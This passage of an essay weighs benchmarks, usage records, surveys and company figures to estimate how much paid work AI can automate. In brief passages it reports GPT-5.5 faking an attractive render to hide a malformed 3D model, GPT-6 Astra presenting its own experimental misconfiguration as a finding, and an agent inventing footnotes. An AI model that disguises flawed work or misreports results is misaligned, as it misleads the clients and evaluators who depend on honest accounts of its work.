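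Accounting for reliability and cost lowers the figure further. If AI is too unreliable at a quarter of the work in the 28%, the share falls to 21%. If AI is also cheaper than people for only two-thirds of what remains, the share falls to 14%.

### GDPval: AI against professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers office work from 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those where people do at least 60% of the tasks on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, and another is to answer an email about a government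 pension plan.

Experts in the same occupation compared AI's work with a professional's on 220 of these tasks, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. The experts may sometimes have guessed which work was AI's, because xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The best model in the first round of GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI operates a computer, instead of a GDPval score. OSWorld 2.0 doesn't sample occupations, so its score doesn't establish what share of work AI can do.

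A win-or-tie rate compares AI's work with a professional's, so it isn't quite a pass rate. If AI were as good as the professionals, it would win half of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. GPT-5.2 Pro tied 14% of the time, so equal skill would have given it a score of 57%. In the 26% of comparisons it lost, some of its work may have been acceptable to an employer, and some may have had serious mistakes. Its wins could also overstate the quality of its work. Brand and Burnham point out that nobody outside the project knows whether the experts judged as a paying customer would or were swayed by presentation.

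Still, the score can be converted into a rough share of wages. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about 32% of the $9.4 trillion in US wages used in the Iceberg Index. Treating 74% as a pass rate gives a share of 24%. But an occupation qualified for GDPval if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, and GDPval doesn't test its non-digital tasks. If digital tasks account for 60% of the pay in these occupations, the share falls to 14%.

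### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on complete projects instead of separate tasks. The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, collected 240 projects, mostly by paying freelancers on Upwork for copies of past work. One project was a 3D model and five animations for a pair of earbuds, which took a person 60 hours. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, though the median cost was $200.

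AI receives the client's brief and accompanying files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's, and AI passes if a majority think its work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. Any two evaluators agreed about 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence of careful grading because AI fails almost every project. Evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree just as often.

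The best system in October 2025, an AI agent called Manus, passed 2.5% of projects. In July 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

People still have to do the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models, but the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and AI is still poor at using the software this requires.

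Weighting the projects by price instead of counting them makes the early scores even lower. Manus passed 2.5% of projects but would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Weighting can also change the ranking. Grok 4 passed more projects than GPT-5 but would have earned less, $858 compared with $1,180.

Fable 5 would often fail a cost test as well. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 of computing per project. If every project used the full amount and 15.8% passed, each success would cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. The actual computing cost was probably lower, but a client would also have to pay someone to identify the successful projects.

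These scores are harder to scale up than GDPval's, because a sample of freelance design and video projects doesn't represent what most remote workers do. Most are employees with continuing responsibilities. Jones and Tonetti treat remote work as half of all paid work, so a score of 15.8% would translate to about 8% of all paid work if the sample were representative.

### The MIT study: thousands of tasks from O*NET

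*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tests AI on the widest range of work. The researchers, most of them at MIT, used GPT-4 to select the O*NET tasks on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. They turned 6,648 of these tasks into about 12,000 examples and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them.

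An answer passed if the manager could use it without edits, which required a rating of at least 7. On average, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. At the lowest standard, most models passed between half and three-quarters of the tasks.

The 60% average does not represent the best AI in 2026 well, because it includes small and old models and none released after 2025. Leading models passed about 60% of 90-minute tasks in mid-2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will pass 88% to 97% of the tasks at the lowest standard. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at the same pace.

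The title refers to two ways that automation might spread. In a crashing wave, AI suddenly goes from failing to succeeding at tasks of a certain length, while in a rising tide it improves at short and long tasks together. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide. If AI passes 60% of tasks of one length, they estimate that it passes about 53% of tasks ten times as long. They report that earlier tests by the research group METR, mostly on software tasks, showed a much steeper decline, equivalent to a drop from 60% to about 34% for the same increase in length.

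It is harder to say what share of tasks AI can do when it improves gradually on most tasks at once. If AI's success rate rises from 60% to 70% on nearly every task, the average pass rate rises by about ten points. But if a task counts as automated only once AI succeeds at it 95% of the time, the share may not change until much later, when many tasks could reach that threshold at about the same time.

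The results by type of work show how much the first screen matters. AI passed 69% of tasks in installation, maintenance and repair, but only 56% in computing and mathematics and 50% in law. The study tests only what AI can do in text, so it counts a mechanic's written work but not the repairs themselves. The higher pass rate therefore doesn't mean that AI is closer to replacing mechanics than programmers.

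Mertens and colleagues warned in an earlier version of the paper that their results don't translate directly into shares of job automation. The survey in that version covered more than 10,000 tasks that were at least partly text-based, slightly over half of the roughly 19,000 in O*NET. Taking 60% of that half gives about 30% of all O*NET tasks by number, and taking 27% gives about 14%. Even these figures are generous, because AI did only the written part of some tasks and each task counts equally, however little time people spend on it.

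### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

When a team tests AI on its own work, the graders know exactly what they would accept. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes three tasks that the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over to AI in February. He asked it to rebuild the interactive website for the *GATE* model, write an article from survey data, and move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites.

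AI failed all three tasks. The rebuilt website worked but gave wrong predictions, and the article had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. The copying task was the easiest for a person but seemed to give AI the most trouble. One agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of doing each task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029. He didn't expect to lose his job then, because he would move on to work that AI still couldn't do.

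By October, Epoch AI had turned this into a regular test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models five kinds of work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the standards for human staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. But all of their work would have been rejected or sent back for changes if an employee had submitted it, so the share of tasks they could fully automate was zero.

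In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their word limits so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A rubric could give the model credit for running the experiment, writing it up and presenting the results, even though its main conclusion was wrong.

Newer models did no better at passing whole tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the standard for employees.

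The test makes AI look worse because Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If the task had stayed in, AI would have passed one task instead of none. If researchers keep removing the tasks that AI has mastered, the score can stay near zero no matter how much of the work AI takes over. The test also covers one small research organisation, so it is better evidence about how AI fails at real work than about the share of work it can do.

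### Why the tests give such different shares

The table compares the four tests.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | MIT study | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Digital tasks from 44 occupations | Freelance projects | Text tasks from O*NET | Its own staff's tasks |
| Typical time for a person | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average | Mostly 1 to 10 hours | Not stated |
| Context | All supplied | All supplied | All in the prompt | AI has to find some of it |
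| Standard | As good as a professional's work | As good as the freelancer's, and a client would accept it | Usable without edits | Meets every requirement for staff |
| Score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 60% on average (models up to 2025) | No tasks passed (November 2026) |

These scores come from different models, but the gap is just as large for a single model. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4% on the Remote Labor Index, and Brand and Burnham thought it might score above 74% on GDPval. The model scored 30% on a third test, APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

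Differences in task length seem to explain little of the gap. Projects in the Remote Labor Index take about four times as long as GDPval tasks. If success fell with length at the rate found in the MIT study, that difference would lower a score of 74% to about 71%. Even the steeper decline METR found would lower it only to 59%. The APEX-Agents tasks are the shortest of the three, at about two hours, yet AI did much worse on them than on GDPval. Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate doesn't fall as projects get longer.

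The amount of context probably matters more. In GDPval, AI receives everything it needs and nothing else. When Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less, AI did worse. APEX-Agents instead places the relevant files among unrelated ones, as on a real office computer. That may be one reason for AI's low scores on it, although its creators also used language models to make the tasks harder.

The MIT study shows most clearly how the pass standard affects the result, because the same answers scored 60% or 27% depending on how good they had to be. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI's work with that of a person who did it well, while the lowest standard in the MIT study requires only a usable result. Epoch AI's standard is stricter in another way, because AI fails a task if it misses a single requirement.

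The choice of tasks may affect the results most. The MIT study keeps only work that suits a text model, and GDPval is mostly research and writing. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that evaluators can look at or listen to, so it has many 3D models, videos and designs, which are still difficult for AI. It leaves out tutoring and teamwork, but also back-end programming, which AI does well. This selection may make AI look worse than it would on remote work as a whole.

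Newer tests choose their tasks differently. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks to GDPval's public set, many from occupations that GDPval leaves out. A typical new task takes a person four hours and comes with six files, compared with 2.3 hours and one file for the public GDPval tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP. Their test concentrates on fields where the best AI is most valuable, such as chip design and biology, and ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first. Their approach is sensible for comparing leading models, but it can't produce an automation share because the tasks don't represent any definite part of the wage bill.

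### Whether the tests overstate or understate automation

Epoch AI argues that tests like GDPval overstate how much work AI can automate. Researchers need tasks they can grade quickly and repeatedly, so they choose ones with clear instructions and a definite end. Real work often involves finding out what a client wants, dealing with conflicting information and revising after feedback. Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI that scores highly on these tests to change how people work without replacing them. People would delegate more tasks to AI, as programmers already do, and spend more of their time planning and checking.

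As evidence, Epoch AI notes that AI matched professionals on GDPval while its effect on the economy remained small. But slow adoption could also explain the small effect, since firms can take years to adopt a technology that already works. AI's failures on Epoch AI's own tasks are stronger evidence because slow adoption can't explain them.

Tests can also understate what AI can do, because researchers often run it with poor tools or too little time. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, AI had only an hour for projects that took people days, and it lacked most of the software it needed. GPT-5 passed 0.8% of projects when it operated a computer through the screen but 1.7% when it typed commands. On GDPval, a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work carefully raised its win rate by five percentage points. Ho spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each of his three tasks and acknowledged that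 he could have got better results from the models.

Both criticisms are right, but the first seems more serious for estimating an automation share. Researchers can fix a poor setup by using the products that firms use. The Center for AI Safety now gives AI up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticises its work. But better tools cannot make up for work that a test never sampled, such as negotiating with a supplier or calming an angry client.

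Better setups also make it harder to measure progress in the models themselves. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 4.2% to 15.8% after both the models and the setup changed, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from better models. Rerunning Opus 4.6 with the new tools would help separate the two effects.

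## Estimating the share from records and surveys of use

Chat records include tasks that people bring to AI but that researchers may not have thought to test. They leave out work done without AI, which must also be measured to calculate the share automated. Surveys of workers can measure that work, though they give much less detail about what AI did.

### How chat records become task shares

The best-known records are in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic gets most of its measures by asking Claude questions about anonymised conversations. Turning those conversations into task shares takes four steps:

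1. Draw a sample of conversations.
2. Match each one to the O*NET task it most resembles.
3. Label it as automation or augmentation.
4. Count the conversations for each task, and credit them to the occupation that typically does that task.

A conversation counts as automation if the user hands Claude a task and adds little or nothing. The user might give a single instruction, such as "translate this document", or make a request and then correct the result, such as by asking for a more casual version of an edited email. In augmentation, the user works through the task with Claude.

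This is a weak test for automation. Someone still has to ask for the translation, read it and decide what to do with it, and the label is the same even if the translation is wrong. Anthropic measures success separately.

The label also depends on which product people use. In the newest edition of the index, from June 2026, Anthropic compares its chat and office products with Claude Code, an agent built mainly for programming. When people produced a blog post or article, the median conversation in the chat and office products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. The requests were similar. If a writer switched to Claude Code, the label could therefore change from augmentation to automation even if AI got no better at writing.

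Each conversation counts once, however much work it involves, so building an app has the same weight as an explanation that uses about a fifteenth as much text. Conversations about building an app use more than three times as much text as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median. Many conversations are also unrelated to paid work. In the chat and office products, personal use makes up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and almost half at weekends.

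According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), an often-quoted figure from an earlier edition is that 49% of jobs used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. This shows how widely AI use has spread across kinds of work, but it doesn't mean that AI does a quarter of the work in those jobs, because a task can count even if only a few people in the occupation use AI for it.

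### Observed exposure and rated exposure

Anthropic also uses these records to calculate "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. Rated exposure, such as the scores from Eloundou and colleagues, is a judgement about which tasks a language model could speed up. To compare the two, Anthropic weights tasks by time within each occupation, then weights occupations by employment. Language models could help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics and 90% in office and administrative work, according to the ratings. Observed exposure is generally lower than rated exposure.

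In the June edition, Anthropic added a third measure by asking Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to records of how they used Claude. Their estimates were generally higher than observed exposure for their occupations and lower than rated exposure. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

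These respondents differ greatly from the US workforce. About 30% work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% are women. Suppose those in computing and mathematics say that AI can do 60% of their work and everyone else says 20%. The average answer is 32%, but weighting the two groups by US employment lowers it to about 22%. Even after this weighting, accountants who use Claude regularly probably have a higher opinion of AI than accountants who don't.

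The survey also shows that conversations are a poor guide to users' occupations. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of sessions matched management tasks. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for tasks other than management. An index built from conversations would count a manager's spreadsheet under whichever occupation typically makes spreadsheets.

### What a national survey of workers found

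*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, provides the best evidence on the whole US workforce. It draws on four waves of a nationally representative online survey, conducted between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker gave a detailed occupation and saw the ten most important work activities that O*NET lists for it. Workers selected the activities they regularly did, then those they had used generative AI for.

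This gives every activity an adoption rate with a clear denominator:

$$\text{adoption rate} = \frac{\text{workers who use AI for the activity}}{\text{workers who do the activity}}$$

Bick and colleagues describe AI use as "widespread but shallow". People use AI in many occupations and for many activities, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers use it. Adoption is highest in business, finance and computing, and for activities such as analysing data and writing. It is lowest in personal services and in work that involves handling equipment or dealing directly with people.

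The low rates within activities suggest that use lags well behind what AI can do. If AI can help one analyst write a report, it can probably help a colleague who writes similar ones, yet often only one of them uses it. Differences in their work must explain some of this, since one analyst's reports may contain confidential data, but they seem unlikely to explain most of it.

Exposure ratings are only a rough guide to who uses AI. Bick and colleagues compared several sets of ratings with their survey and found that the ratings explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations. Clerical workers use AI less than the ratings predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. People with a lot of control over how they work tend to use it more than predicted.

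The survey is much better than chat records for estimating how many workers use AI, but no better for measuring automation. It asks whether people used AI to help with an activity, so AI that wrote a whole report counts the same as AI that suggested a title. Workers may also forget occasional use, or not realise that software they use every day contains AI.

### Why chat records contain so much editing

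Bick and colleagues also compared their results with task shares based on chats with Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The four sources matched poorly, and no two had a correlation above 0.4.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from how classifiers match chats to tasks. O*NET often describes an activity together with its purpose in a particular job, but a classifier usually has only the text of the chat. When a nurse asks for help rewording a leaflet, the work is part of teaching patients about their treatment. The text resembles an editing request, though, so the classifier may count the chat towards an editing occupation.

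More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents", though only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. The ten most common activities accounted for 46% to 61% of use in the chat records, compared with 22% in the survey.

This makes AI use look concentrated in fewer kinds of work than it is. It also undermines estimates of which occupations use AI most, including, according to Bick and colleagues, the research behind observed exposure. They suggest that chat records are better suited to measuring basic activities such as writing, where knowing the user's job matters less. That seems right, but calculating a wage-weighted automation share from basic activities still requires knowing who does them and what they earn.

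### What one example looks like in each measure

Suppose 1,000 analysts each write ten reports a month. One hundred of them use AI for one report each, and AI writes 80 of those reports with little input.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of listed tasks for which someone uses AI | 100% (one of one) |
| Share of conversations that count as automation | 80% |
| Share of analysts who use AI for reports | 10% |
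| Share of reports written with AI | 1% |
| Share of reports that AI wrote with little input | 0.8% |

Only the last row resembles an automation share, and it is the hardest to measure because it requires counting the reports people wrote without AI. The other measures are useful for other purposes, such as showing how far a tool has spread (the 10%) or how people use it once they have it (the 80%).

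Figures about users can mislead in the same way. OpenAI reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of the users of Codex, its coding agent, asked it to do at least one task that would take a person over an hour. A user who did this once that month counts the same as one who did it all day.

### Shares measured inside AI companies

AI companies can measure their own use more closely because they have records of both the agents and the staff. In mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's ratio at 6 to 1 in August.

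By these ratios, agents accounted for 76% of the hours worked at OpenAI's research organisation and 86% at Anthropic, but running time is a poor measure of work. An agent that spends six hours on a bug that a person could fix in one has done at most an hour's work, and nothing useful if it fails. The ratio also rises whenever someone starts another agent, whether or not its work is useful. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 ratio doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace.

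Success rates are more informative. In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of work mattered more than the length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

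OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, and this could have a large effect. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of simple tasks and 20% of hard ones. If 5% of the tasks they receive are simple, their overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at, and the share of simple tasks rises to 43%, the rate rises to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers could also have started to give agents harder tasks, and then the figures would understate the improvement. This second possibility seems more likely, because OpenAI's September report describes a shift towards longer and higher-level tasks.

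The 46% also covers only the tasks that researchers gave to agents. If researchers hand over half of their two-to-four-hour tasks and do the rest themselves, agents finish 23% of all such tasks unaided. The tasks researchers keep may be the most important ones. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced, but deciding what to work on takes few words, so measuring work by the amount of text gives planning very little weight.

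The share also depends heavily on whether tasks completed with human help count. In the six months before the September report, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed needed at least one human intervention. Counting all of these tasks would give a share more than twice as high as counting only those completed without help.

Google DeepMind's figures show the same contrast. In October 2026, according to Decrypt, the company said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The automated share is therefore over half when measured by code written, but about 12% when measured by changes AI made alone.

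| Measure | Company | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' part of all hours worked | Anthropic | 86% |
| Agents' part of all hours worked | OpenAI (research) | 76% |
| Production code written by AI | Google DeepMind | Over half |
| 2–4 hour tasks given to agents and finished unaided | OpenAI (research) | 46% |
| 4–8 hour tasks given to agents and finished unaided | OpenAI (research) | 35% |
| Code changes that needed no person | Google DeepMind | About 12% |

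Measurements of a single team could span nearly this whole range. Suppose AI writes 75% of a team's code and makes 12% of the code changes on its own. Those changes are small, so they would have taken only 6% of the team's coding time. If coding takes 40% of the working week, AI has fully taken over 2.4% of the team's work. A company could truthfully quote the 75% to impress investors or the 2.4% to reassure regulators.

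OpenAI also asked its researchers a hypothetical question that resembles Cotra's removal test. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep its best coding agents. This suggests that the agents are very valuable but still short of parity, the point where the team would rather lose all its people than its AI. Hypothetical answers are weak evidence, but the question is at least an attempt to measure how much the work depends on AI.

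### When heavy use adds work

AI can do a large share of today's work without having taken over anything that people used to do. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, says that the company's engineers each submitted 5.1 times as many code changes as in December 2025. Suppose an engineer who used to make ten changes a week still makes those ten, and AI makes another 41. AI then makes 80% of this year's changes but has taken over none of last year's workload. The real division is unknown, and AI has probably taken over some of the work that engineers used to do.

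Agents also create new work for people. 박 reports that interactive sessions at Anthropic spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person. In a sample of chats, the share about managing agents, such as writing instructions for them or building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Some of this output must therefore go unread, and it is hard to say whether an unread report should count as work.

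Employment records can show replacement that records of use miss, but they are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but less hiring. At Anthropic, the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. But the company also tripled in size within a year, and if it hired three times as many technical staff as before, it would have hired the same number of juniors.

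So far, heavy use of AI has not clearly changed the economy as a whole. In July 2026, Fortune quoted Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory as saying that, in its research, the company did not "see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Unemployment in June was 4.2%. The lack of a clear change is consistent with AI mostly adding work, but also with firms having only begun to reorganise around it.

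The clearest evidence of replacement comes from records of what people have stopped doing. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold regular sessions to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents got better at fixing them, and one team ended its sessions. AI seems to have taken over most of this work, but the people who ran the sessions still have jobs and now spend the time improving other systems.
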